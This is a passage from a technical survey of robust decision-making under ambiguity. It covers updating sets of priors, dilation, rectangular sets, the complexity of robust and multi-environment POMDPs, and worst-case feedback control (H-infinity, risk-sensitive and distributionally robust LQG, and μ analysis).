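Prior-by-prior updating conditions every member of the set C on the observed event E, and drops only the members that gave E zero probability. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the members that gave E the highest probability, and conditions those:

$$C_E=\{P(\cdot\mid E):P\in C,\ P(E)>0\},\qquad C_E^{\mathrm{ML}}=\{P(\cdot\mid E):P\in C,\ P(E)=\max_{Q\in C}Q(E)\}.$$

Suppose C contains two priors for action A. Trials are independent under both, with a success probability of 0.95 under one and 0.85 under the other. If A succeeds in 95 of 100 trials, the data are about 160 times as likely under the first prior. Prior-by-prior updating still keeps both priors. Because the trials are independent, neither prior's prediction for the next trial changes, so A's worst-case value stays at −6.5 however much data the planner collects.

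Maximum-likelihood updating drops p = 0.85, which raises A's value to 4.5. But it would have dropped p = 0.85 after a single success, even though a success is only 12 per cent more likely under the other prior. The result can also depend on when the planner updates. A success followed by a failure is more likely under p = 0.85, but a planner who updated after the success would already have discarded that prior.

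*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives a more extreme example. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs, which breaks either one cupcake or ten, depending on the height of the stairs. A passer-by then reports that the first 990 are intact. The probability that these 990 are intact is 1 per cent if one cupcake is broken and about 4 × 10<sup>−24</sup> if ten are. Prior-by-prior updating keeps both hypotheses, so the worst case for continuing the delivery is as bad as before.

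Halpern and Leung instead give each prior a weight, equal to its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood in the set, and use the weights in a regret-based rule. After the 100 trials, p = 0.85 has a weight of about 0.006. Unlike maximum-likelihood updating, this method gives the same result regardless of the order in which the information arrives. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed dropping every prior whose relative likelihood falls below a threshold, which the planner has to choose somewhat arbitrarily. Weighting by likelihood makes sense only if the same process generates all the data.

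Prior-by-prior updating does allow learning if the priors are less dogmatic. Suppose each prior puts a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 on p = 0.95 and the rest on p = 0.85. The same 100 trials then raise the lowest weight on p = 0.95 from 0.1 to about 0.95, and A's worst-case value from −5.4 to 3.9.

### Dilation

New information can also make a planner less certain under every possible answer. Let X be a fair coin and Y an independent coin that lands heads with an unknown probability q, anywhere from 0 to 1. The planner will learn only whether the two coins match. They match with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every q, and by Bayes' rule

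$$P(X=\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{q/2}{1/2}=q,\qquad P(X=\text{heads}\mid\text{no match})=1-q.$$

Before the planner hears the answer, the probability of heads on X is exactly ½. Afterwards it can be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the answer is. This is a simple case of dilation. Maximum-likelihood updating does not prevent it, because each answer has the same probability under every prior.

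Consider a ticket that pays 1 if X lands heads. It is worth 0.50 beforehand, so the planner buys it for 0.40. Once the planner learns whether the coins match, the ticket's worst-case value is 0 after either answer, so the planner regrets the purchase and would sell the ticket for 0.05. Buying and then selling loses 0.35 for certain, whereas buying and holding had an expected gain of 0.10 under every prior.

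The wide interval is reasonable in itself. If q were known to be 0.9, a match would be strong evidence for heads, but a planner who doesn't know q can't tell whether a match favors heads or tails. The conflict arises because the worst case is q = 0 after a match and q = 1 after a mismatch. The same coin can't have both biases, and for any single q the two conditional probabilities average to ½.

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) traces the conflict to a confusion between two games. In one, an opponent picks the prior before anyone sees the observation, so the planner should follow the plan that was best at the start. In the other, the opponent picks it after seeing the observation, so the planner should condition on the observation. The first game describes the ticket problem better, because a coin's bias doesn't change when someone reads out the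 answer.

### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider's solution, published in 2003, is to enlarge the set until the two games agree. Their enlarged set, the hull ⟨C⟩, contains every distribution that takes the probabilities of the observations from one member of C and the conditional distribution after each observation from any other member. A set is rectangular if it equals its hull. The worst case can then be computed backwards, one observation at a time:

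$$\min_{P\in\langle C\rangle}\mathbb{E}_P[u]=\min_{P\in C}\sum_x P(x)\min_{Q\in C_x}\mathbb{E}_Q[u],$$

where C<sub>x</sub> is C after prior-by-prior updating on the observation x. Economists call this model recursive multiple priors. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, any rule that is optimal after every observation was also optimal beforehand. The converse holds if every prior gives each observation a positive probability.

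But the hull can contain priors that the planner knows to be false. In the coin problem, it combines q = 0 after a match with q = 1 after a mismatch, so the probability of heads on X can be anything from 0 to 1 even before the news. The planner then wouldn't pay anything for the ticket, so they no longer buy it and regret it later.

The same thing happens in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn when the planner will learn whether the ball is yellow. One prior in the hull gives red probability 1, although the planner knows that exactly 30 of the balls are red. The worst-case value of betting on "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, while "red or yellow" stays at 1/3. The planner no longer has a reason to refuse the information, but now prefers "red or yellow", which reverses the choice that the set of priors was meant to explain.

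Whether a set of priors is rectangular depends on what the planner will learn. If the planner were going to see Y itself, the original set for the two coins would already be rectangular, since X is fair whatever Y shows. A planner who relies on rectangularity must therefore know in advance which variables it will observe and in what order.

Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, objects that this approach fits poorly with learning about a constant. Investors often treat past returns as exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. Knox shows that a planner with several priors can't keep all of them exchangeable while ignoring what would have happened under other observations, as recursive multiple priors requires. For instance, the hull of a set of constant success probabilities includes a process whose success probability is 0.95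 on the first trial and 0.6 on the second. Knox drops the requirement to ignore counterfactuals, which allows a wider class of sets he calls prismatic.

### Keeping the plan or ignoring the news

A planner who can commit to a plan does not need to enlarge the set. In the coin problem, the planner buys the ticket, holds it whatever the answer, and keeps the expected gain of 0.10. But the planner must carry out actions that look wrong under the updated set, and must remember the branches that did not occur, because the best action now can depend on what the plan would have done there. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps a record of the payoffs in those branches for this reason. The planner also can no longer use the backward calculation and may have to compare whole plans.

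Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, show how much committing to a rule in advance can matter for learning. Their planner sees n signals about which of two states is true, but does not know how accurate the signals are. The planner reports a probability, aiming to minimise the worst-case regret relative to someone who knows the accuracy. If Nature could choose the accuracy separately for each possible data set, more data would not reduce that regret. A planner who commits to a reporting rule in advance faces a single accuracy across all data sets. With one signal whose accuracy lies between 50 and 100 per cent, this planner reports a probability of 0.75 for the state the signal favours. As n grows, the planner eventually learns the state if the signals are at all informative, but the error shrinks like e<sup>−C√n</sup>, where C is a constant, more slowly than exponentially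 in n.

Sometimes the best plan is to ignore the observation. Grünwald and Halpern consider a planner who must predict Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing a binary X that may be related to Y in any way. Always predicting 1 is wrong a third of the time. No plan can guarantee better, because X may be independent of Y and so useless for predicting it. A planner who conditions each prior on X finds that the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever value X takes. The best guarantee then comes from tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time.

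Conditioning can do much worse than that. Suppose a planner has two priors. Under the first, X is 0 with probability 0.99, and Y differs from X with probability 0.99 whatever X is. Under the second, X is 1 with probability 0.99, and Y equals X with probability 0.99 whatever X is. Always predicting Y = 1 is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time under either prior. But after the planner sees X = 0, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.99 under the first prior and 0.01 under the second, so a planner who conditions prior by prior tosses a coin to predict Y. Maximum-likelihood updating works well here, because X = 0 is 99 times as likely under the first prior.

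Ignoring information does not always work either, because it discards evidence even when that evidence is useful under every prior. Grünwald and Halpern use a variant of the Monty Hall problem to show that the best plan may be neither to condition on the observation nor to ignore it.

### Rectangular priors and rectangular transitions

When the set of transition probabilities is rectangular, as in robust MDPs, Nature can choose the probabilities for each state independently of its choices for other states. Rectangularity of priors is a stronger condition whenever the process can return to a state, because it lets Nature choose independently after each history, and so differently on each visit to the same state.

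With a fixed policy and an s-rectangular uncertainty set, we can treat each action and the state that follows as one observation. The resulting set of priors over histories is rectangular if Nature may choose new transition probabilities at every step, but generally not if Nature chooses only once, because two histories that end in the same state then share the same transition probabilities. That is why letting p vary raised the chance of reaching the good state and then the bad one in the earlier three-state problem.

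This difference does not affect the planner's worst-case value if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex, because Nature then gains nothing by changing its choices over time. Grand-Clément shows that if Nature can choose again at every step after seeing the current state, any uncertainty set gives the same value as its rectangular hull, and the planner gains nothing from learning. These results assume that the planner sees the state.

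### From a belief to a set of beliefs

In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the planner sees only an observation o, which has probability O(o | s) in state s. With a known model, the planner can summarise the past by a belief b, a distribution over the current state. After taking action a and observing o, the new belief is

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

In a POMDP, the belief serves as the state of an ordinary MDP with infinitely many states. In a robust POMDP, each candidate model produces its own belief from the same history, so the planner has a set of beliefs.

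For example, a machine starts in good condition and becomes worn with a constant monthly probability p between 0.05 and 0.15, but the owner can't see the wear. After three months without any information, the probability of wear is between 14 and 39 per cent. A sensor then sounds an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is worn and 0.1 if it is good. The range becomes 57 to 83 per cent after an alarm and 4 to 12 per cent after silence. The owner has to keep track of which belief goes with which p, because p also affects future wear.

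Applying the worst-case rule to the current set of beliefs and working backwards can give the wrong answer even when the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, as the coin problem shows. The first transition tosses Y with the unknown probability q, the second tosses the fair coin X, and the planner observes only whether they match. The planner then chooses between 0.40 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if X is heads. Always betting is worth 0.50 for every q. But after either observation, the probability that X is heads ranges from 0 to 1 over the set of beliefs, so the backward calculation selects the safe 0.40, which would be right only if Nature could choose q after the observation.

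### What Nature knows and when it moves

In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) describe robust POMDPs as games and use "stickiness" for the point at which Nature's choices become permanent. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade causes an unknown but fixed drift, while the effect of wind can change at every step. In an intermediate case, a city may try out several positions for its no-fly-zone monitors before settling on one.

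These assumptions change the value of the problem. In one small sa-rectangular example, the planner can guarantee 66⅔ if Nature's choices are fixed from the start, but only 65½ if Nature can choose again at each step. With hidden states, the planner generally uses memory, so Nature can also gain by reacting to earlier observations. In another example, where the states are visible and both actions depend on the same p, the planner gets 150 if Nature moves first and 30 if Nature sees the planner's action first. Nature chooses p = 0.5 in the first case, and in the second it chooses 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other.

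Nature may also have to act without seeing the state. In Grand-Clément's two-state example, the next state is the first one with probability p, whatever the current state. The planner receives a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. With a fixed p and γ = 0.9, the planner gets at least 4.99. If p can change, Nature alternates it between 0 and 1, so the state changes at every step and the planner gets nothing. Nature doesn't need to see the current state to do this, because its own choices determine that state. In general, though, Nature faces a POMDP of its own if it learns the state too late.

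Bovy, Suilen and their co-authors prove that, for a finite number of steps, the order of the planner's maximum and Nature's minimum can be swapped, so the planner has an optimal policy. They leave open whether this also holds for discounted problems that never end.

### How hard hidden states are

It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an ordinary POMDP has a policy that reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and its complete problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. For discounted reward over an infinite horizon, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every case correctly.

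Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study robust POMDPs in which the planner must reach a target or avoid a failure over an unlimited time. Nature can choose again at every step, and the input lists the corners of each sa-rectangular set. They show how to convert these problems into partially observed games, and the games back into robust POMDPs, with only a linear increase in size. Known results about the games then carry over:

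| Can the planner... | Both see the state | Only Nature sees it | Neither sees it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid failure on every possible path? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| reach the target with probability 1? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| reach it with probability as close to 1 as desired? | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| reach it with at least a given probability? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

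EXPTIME-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case. A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short proofs. The last two questions are already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, so their undecidability does not come from robustness.

### A hidden choice from a finite list

Planning is easier in one respect if the only uncertainty is which of a few known models is true. A multiple-environment MDP is a list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them is true throughout, and the planner sees the state but not which MDP is the true one.

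*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with packs of cards. Someone has removed one card from a pack of 52. The planner can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before guessing once which card is missing. Waiting until all 51 remaining cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, wins with probability 1. If someone has instead added a duplicate card, the planner can guess the card seen most often. More draws then bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired, but never to 1 exactly.

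Deciding whether the planner can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is PSPACE-complete for these problems, but takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. Chatterjee and colleagues also give an algorithm that approximates the best guaranteed probability of success to any accuracy, which no algorithm can do for POMDPs in general. Their algorithm needs doubly exponential memory, and approximating that probability is NP-hard even with two environments and no way to return to a state.

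With a finite horizon, hiding the environment raises the complexity of an ordinary MDP from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete, but it does not put a POMDP in a harder class. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this pattern. If Nature picks the environment at random, its identity becomes one more hidden variable. A planner who observes nothing still faces the same kind of problem, which stays NP-complete, but an MDP is no longer fully observable. Even uncertainty about the sensors alone, with known transitions and rewards, can make the problem PSPACE-complete.

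The problem is still hard when the policy can depend only on the current observation and the time. For most kinds of POMDP, finding the best such policy is NP-complete. With several environments, it becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem whose complexity class lies between NP and PSPACE.

### Solvers for several environments

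Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, keep one belief per environment and delete an environment when an observation rules it out. They represent each deterministic policy by a list of its expected rewards in each environment. Randomising between policies averages their lists, and with n environments the planner never needs to mix more than n policies. Randomising can be essential. In one example, tossing a coin between two actions guarantees an expected reward of 0.75, although neither action is the best in either environment.

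Their solver builds these lists for longer and longer horizons and discards any list that another one beats in every environment. They compared it with the exact version of an algorithm from *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), allowing an hour per problem. On the reported problems that both methods finished, the new solver was between about two and 13,000 times as fast. It also solved several that the older method did not:

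| Problem | States | Environments | Steps | Time of new solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rock samples | 574 | 35 | 5 | 13 minutes |
| Collecting rock samples | 32 | 2 | 7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Robot navigation | 48 | 2 | 6 | 15 minutes |
| Identifying friend or foe | 15 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 minutes |

The number of steps affects the running time more than the number of states does, and the longest horizon solved was seven steps. Cutting off a discounted problem there would be a crude approximation, since with γ = 0.9 nearly half of the maximum possible reward comes after the seventh step.

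*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) aims at larger problems by limiting the planner to a controller with a fixed amount of memory. Because the environment stays fixed, the planner avoids the excess caution of methods that let it change at every step. But the method does not compute the best value over all policies, and it relies on subgradient descent, which can stop at a poor policy, as in Kitamura's counterexample.

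## Worst-case design of feedback controllers

Exact solvers for hidden-state problems with several candidate models can plan only about seven steps ahead. Control engineers have long solved robust problems with continuous states, noisy sensors and no final step, provided that the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and Nature may choose a new disturbance at every step. If the unknowns are instead a few fixed numbers in the model, the problem becomes NP-hard again.

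### Linear-quadratic control and its missing margin

In a linear system, the next state is x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u is the control input, w is noise, and A and B are known matrices. The engineer wants to minimise the expected total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises deviations of the state from zero and control effort. If the controller can observe the state, the best rule is linear, u = −Kx. The gain K comes from a Riccati equation, which is the Bellman equation for a quadratic value function. If the sensors are noisy and all the noise is Gaussian, a Kalman filter computes the expected state from the readings, and the best controller applies the same K to that estimate. This combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

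A controller that observes the state has a built-in safety margin. In continuous time, with one input, the system stays stable if the actuator multiplies every command by any factor above one half. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no such guarantee.

Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost, σ the intensity of the noise, and m the true strength of the actuator, which the model takes to be 1. The system is unstable whenever

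$$m\ge 1+\frac{1}{fd},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and an actuator that is 1 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each command, so an error in the actuator also corrupts the state estimate. Raising q or σ shrinks the margin further, although engineers had often raised them hoping to make a design less sensitive.

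### The disturbance as an opponent

H-infinity control, which George Zames proposed in 1981, drops the assumption that the noise is random. Instead, an adversary chooses the disturbance w to maximize the cost minus a penalty of γ² for each unit of w², where γ is an attenuation level, not a discount factor.

Take the scalar system x′ = x + u + w, with a cost of x² + u² at each step, and suppose the controller observes x but must choose u before w occurs. If the value of the game is hx², then

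$$hx^2=\min_u\max_w\bigl\{x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2+h(x+u+w)^2\bigr\}.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives u = −hx′ for the controller and w = hx′/γ² for Nature. Substituting both into the dynamics gives x′ = x/(1 + h − h/γ²), and putting this back into the value equation leaves

$$h=1+\frac{h}{1+h-h/\gamma^2}.$$

This is the ordinary Riccati equation with the extra term −h/γ². The control rule is u = −kx with k = h − 1. For a system with matrices, in which the disturbance enters as Dw, the equation becomes

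$$H=Q+A^{\top}H\bigl[I+(BR^{-1}B^{\top}-\gamma^{-2}DD^{\top})H\bigr]^{-1}A.$$

Solving the Riccati equation for the worst-case controller takes about as much computation as solving the one for ordinary linear-quadratic control. If the controller has only noisy measurements, the engineer also solves a second Riccati equation for the filter and checks a condition that links the two solutions.

The solution guarantees that, starting from x = 0, the total of x² + u² is at most γ² times the total of w², for every possible disturbance. For the scalar system, different prices give these controllers:

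| γ² | h | Gain k | Average cost under random noise of variance 1 | Highest ratio of total cost to total w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 1.758 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1.823 | 0.823 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For gains up to 1, the most harmful disturbance is a constant push. It holds the state at w/k and forces the controller to spend u = −w at every step, so the ratio is 1 + 1/k². A gain above 1 overcorrects, and an alternating disturbance then does more harm. (The name H-infinity refers to a norm that measures the largest amplification over all frequencies.)

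No controller can guarantee a ratio below 2. At γ² = 1.9, for example, h rises from 0 to 1, then 1.68, then 1.94 as we work backwards from the final step. One step earlier, each extra unit of w² subtracts 1.9 from Nature's payoff but adds as much as 1.94 through the later cost, so Nature can increase its payoff without limit by making w larger.

The same bound protects against errors in the model. Suppose the true system is x′ = (1 + a)x + (1 + b)u. The error ax + bu acts like a disturbance, and its square is at most (a² + b²)(x² + u²). The system therefore stays stable if a² + b² is less than one divided by the ratio in the last column. This limit is 0.276 for the ordinary controller and 0.5 for the controller with k = 1. But the controller with k = 1 has a 24 per cent higher cost when the model is right and the noise is random.

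### Exponential costs and relative entropy

Risk-sensitive control gives the same controllers from a different starting point. The noise is random again, but the engineer minimises λ log E[e<sup>C/λ</sup>], where C is the total cost. The exponential gives extra weight to high-cost outcomes. By the formula behind multiplier preferences, with cost in place of utility, this is the same as minimising the largest value, over all priors P, of the expected cost under P minus λ times the relative entropy of P from the nominal noise distribution Q.

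To see the link with H-infinity control, suppose each w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under Q. Shifting its mean by g adds g²/2 to the relative entropy, so Nature's penalty is λg²/2. This equals the H-infinity penalty γ²g² when λ = 2γ². Nature can also change the variance, but this only adds a constant to the cost and does not affect the choice of u. The Riccati equation and the gains are therefore the same as in H-infinity control. At γ² = 4, the worst-case prior gives the noise a mean of 0.19x and a variance of 1.78. The noise then tends to push the state away from zero, so the expected next state is 0.43x instead of 0.24x. When γ² is below 2, the expected exponential cost is infinite for every controller if the horizon is long enough, which Peter Whittle called "neurotic breakdown".

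David Jacobson solved the exponential problem for linear systems in 1973 and noticed its connection with games. Whittle extended the solution to noisy observations in 1981. In 2000, Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis set a hard limit on relative entropy and used a multiplier to turn the resulting problem into risk-sensitive control. Hansen and Sargent later combined these methods with economists' axiomatic theories of choice.

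*Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice* (Pathak, 2002) explains the continuous-time version that economists often use. The nominal model has a drift plus random shocks. An alternative model can add a distortion g to the shocks but cannot change their volatility, because that would make the relative entropy infinite. The relative entropy is then the expected discounted total of g²/2, so choosing a worst-case prior again means choosing a disturbance with a quadratic penalty.

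### Price or budget

The maxmin rule limits the prior's relative entropy, R(P‖Q) ≤ η, instead of penalizing it. In the scalar example, the worst-case prior at γ² = 4 has a relative entropy of about 0.142 nats per step. If relative entropy per step can be at most that much on average, the gain of 0.758 is also optimal for the constrained problem. Its worst-case average cost is 3.45, compared with 3.62 for the ordinary controller under the same limit. For any constrained problem of this kind, some penalty weight leads to the same controller.

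But no single value of the penalty γ² ranks all the options as the fixed budget does. As with multiplier preferences, the choice depends on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost while γ² stays at 4 raises the gain from 0.758 to 1, but changes nothing under a fixed budget. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, point out that, as a result, no single set of distributions makes worst-case control equivalent to risk-sensitive control for every cost function.

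Economists have argued over how much this matters. Hansen, Sargent and two co-authors defended the penalty version partly because it gives the same solution as a problem that limits Nature, which fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Pathak objects that the two agree only at the optimum, so the match does not show that they rank other plans the same way. He is more critical of Pascal Maenhout, who made portfolio problems easier to solve by letting the penalty vary with the investor's value function. Pathak argues that this breaks the link to Gilboa and Schmeidler altogether. He shows that recursive multiple priors, which limit Nature separately at each moment, lead to similar formulas but different predictions about how choices respond to changes in the problem.

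A lifetime budget also complicates planning. Pathak compares the planner to a pilot who must track how much of the entropy budget past instrument errors have used. A constant penalty on entropy avoids this tracking, but neither the penalty nor the budget lets the pilot learn how unreliable the instruments are.

The dispute has few consequences for an engineer who only needs a good controller and can treat the penalty weight as a setting to adjust. It matters more to someone who wants to say which models a controller protects against, or to use the same degree of caution in two different problems. The penalty can also apply to other distances. Hafsi and colleagues list two papers, one by Yang and one by Kim and Yang, that penalise the Wasserstein distance and again solve Riccati equations.

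### Several separate unknowns

H-infinity control can be too cautious when the engineer knows where the errors are. The mass of a vehicle and the stiffness of a spring may both be uncertain, for instance, but an error in one does not turn into an error in the other. Engineers collect such unknowns in a block-diagonal matrix Δ and put the rest of the closed loop in a matrix M. The system is on the edge of instability when I − MΔ is singular. The structured singular value, written μ, is based on the size of the smallest Δ that makes this happen:

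$$\mu_\Delta(M)=\frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta):\det(I-M\Delta)=0\}}.$$

Here σ̄ is the largest singular value, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. μ is zero if no allowed Δ makes I − MΔ singular. Suppose the nominal system is stable and the errors are scaled to have size at most 1. Then the system is stable for every allowed error if μ is below 1 at every frequency.

For example, let

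$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}\delta_1&0\\0&\delta_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is 1 − δ₁δ₂, so at least one of the errors must reach size 1 to cause instability, and μ = 1. If Δ could be any matrix, a single off-diagonal entry of 0.1 would be enough, so ignoring the structure of Δ makes the system look ten times more fragile than it is.

Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) that deciding whether μ is at least a given number is NP-hard when some or all of the unknowns are real numbers, such as masses. They start from the problem of maximising, over a box, a quadratic function that curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They treat each variable's range as an uncertain parameter and the quadratic function as the system's performance. The resulting μ problem has fewer than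 four times as many parameters as the original, so a fast method for μ would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

*On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) shows that computing μ remains NP-hard even when all the unknowns are complex-valued, the kind engineers use to represent dynamics missing from the model. For real unknowns, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an upper bound within a fixed factor of μ unless P = NP.

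In the H-infinity game, Nature can choose each w afresh, which resembles a rectangular robust MDP. An uncertain mass is closer to a linked robust MDP, because it has the same value at every moment and can affect several parts of the system at once.

Engineers usually compute upper and lower bounds on μ instead of μ itself. For the upper bound, they multiply M by a matrix D on the left and by its inverse on the right. If D matches the structure of Δ, this rescaling leaves μ unchanged but can reduce the largest singular value, which is never below μ. In the example, making the second entry of a diagonal D ten times the first turns both non-zero entries of M into 1, so the upper bound falls from 10 to 1. Finding the best D is a convex problem. For the lower bound, engineers search for a Δ that makes the system unstable, such as δ₁ = δ₂ = 1 in the example. Both bounds are then 1, so μ is exactly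 1.

An upper bound below 1 proves that the system is stable for all allowed errors, while a lower bound above 1 comes with a specific allowed error that makes it unstable. If 1 lies between the bounds, the engineer can divide the parameter ranges into smaller pieces and test each one, but the number of pieces may grow exponentially. ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, used benchmark problems to compare methods for computing the lower bound. It found a method by Young and Doyle the most efficient for complex and mixed unknowns, with very accurate results in very little computing time. Braatz and colleagues likewise expected approximations to work on typical problems, despite the hardness result.

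Special structure can also make μ easy to compute. Young and Doyle give an exact solution when M has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. They also show that if M is real and each unknown appears only once, knowing that the unknowns are real does not tighten the usual upper bounds.

### Unknown noise distributions

Recent work on LQG control treats A and B as known and considers a set of possible noise distributions. The effect of robustness depends heavily on how the noise is constrained. If the noise must have mean zero and be independent over time, and the controller observes the state, designing for the worst case gives the same controller as standard LQG. In the scalar example, the best gain is 0.618 for every such noise distribution. H-infinity control uses higher gains because it allows the disturbance to depend on the state.

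With noisy sensors, the distribution matters even if the noise is independent, because it determines how much weight to give each reading. Suppose the state and the sensor error each have a standard deviation of 1. The best linear estimate multiplies the reading by 0.5. If the sensor error's standard deviation might be as high as 1.5, the worst-case rule multiplies the reading by 0.31.

Taşkesen and her co-authors studied this problem in 2023 with a separate 2-Wasserstein ball around each Gaussian noise distribution. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They proved that a linear controller is still optimal, even though the balls contain many non-Gaussian distributions and the controller may use any function of past readings.

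The proof bounds the game's value above and below using two simpler games. The first requires a linear controller but lets Nature choose any distribution whose covariance is close enough to the nominal one, which can only raise the cost. The second restricts Nature to Gaussian distributions, which can only lower the cost. The controller's best response in the second game is linear, by standard LQG theory. Both games depend only on covariances, and a minimax theorem shows that they have the same value. The worst-case distribution is therefore Gaussian, and the engineer can find the robust controller by running a Kalman filter with the worst-case covariances.

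*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) extends the result to infinite-horizon problems and to relative entropy balls, moment sets and several others. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues also prove there that Nature always inflates the nominal covariances. As a simple safeguard, they suggest scaling up the nominal covariance and solving the ordinary problem. This helps only if it changes the balance between the sources of noise, because multiplying every covariance by the same factor leaves the LQG controller unchanged. It also does not protect against errors in A or B. In Doyle's example, assuming more noise shrinks the actuator margin.

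Their algorithm alternates between solving an ordinary LQG problem and moving the covariances towards Nature's best response. For systems with ten state variables and a horizon of ten steps, it reached a highly accurate solution in about 50 rounds. It was faster than a general semidefinite programming solver at every horizon tested. In a separate test with two state variables and two steps, the robust controller greatly reduced the worst-case cost and barely raised the cost under the nominal distribution. These systems were easy to control, since without any input the state would shrink to a small fraction of its size within a few steps.

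Real disturbances, such as wind or electricity demand, are often correlated over time. *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Nylöf, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) puts one Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of all the noise, so the worst-case distribution can include these correlations. The best controller is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. The paper's fastest algorithm was about twenty times as fast as the basic version. The semidefinite solver ran out of memory on a laptop with 36 GB when the system had more than 15 state variables. In a simulation of a 20-node power network over just two time steps, the new controller had a lower cost than both LQG and the earlier robust controller once the correlations were strong enough, and only a slightly higher cost when they were weak.

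Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, bound how much higher the cost of a robust linear controller can be than that of one designed for the true distribution. If the noise covariance is the identity matrix and the ball of radius ρ contains the true distribution, the extra cost is at most about 2ρ(2 + ρ) times the ideal cost. This bound is about 4 per cent for ρ = 0.01 and 42 per cent for ρ = 0.1. In their simulations, a small radius reduced the true cost when the controller had only 50 or 100 noise samples, but with much more data, any increase in the radius raised the cost.

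The bound is less useful for estimating how much data an engineer needs, because a Wasserstein radius shrinks slowly as samples are added when there are many uncertain quantities. Here every noise variable at every step counts as one. The small test system, with two state variables and five steps, has 14 uncertain quantities, so halving the acceptable extra cost multiplies the required number of samples by about 16,000. In the simulations, however, the cost bound often held with far fewer samples, even when the true distribution lay outside the ball.

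### Limits and predictive control

Most machines have limits on their states and inputs, and under these limits the result that linear controllers are optimal no longer holds. If an actuator can deliver at most 1 unit and the noise is unbounded, the rule u = −0.6x will eventually require more than that. Model predictive control handles limits by planning over a short horizon, applying only the first input, and planning again from the next state. Robust versions usually search for the best affine rule within each plan. This keeps the computation manageable, but Taşkesen et al. note that there is no proof that the rule is optimal.

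The set of distributions also determines how far the plan must stay from each limit. Suppose a temperature must stay below its limit with 95 per cent probability. If the forecast error is Gaussian, the planned temperature must be 1.64 standard deviations below the limit. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance of the error, the gap must be 4.36 standard deviations, which may rule out most of the useful operating range.

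Replanning at every step also changes what the radius means. One ball over the whole horizon gives Nature a single budget, but a predictive controller that draws a new ball at each step renews that budget each time. The worst-case cost computed for the first plan therefore doesn't apply to the controller's actual behaviour.

Taşkesen, Nylöf, Martin and their co-authors tested their controllers only in computer simulations, where each controller used an exact model of the system's dynamics. These tests therefore do not show how the controllers would perform with the kind of actuator error in Doyle's example.

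## Learning worst-case policies from samples and with neural networks

In reinforcement learning, the planner can usually only estimate the nominal transition probabilities from sampled transitions, often from a simulator. More samples improve the estimate, but they don't close the gap between the simulator and the real environment. The planner therefore picks a radius large enough to cover that gap and keeps it fixed as the data accumulate.

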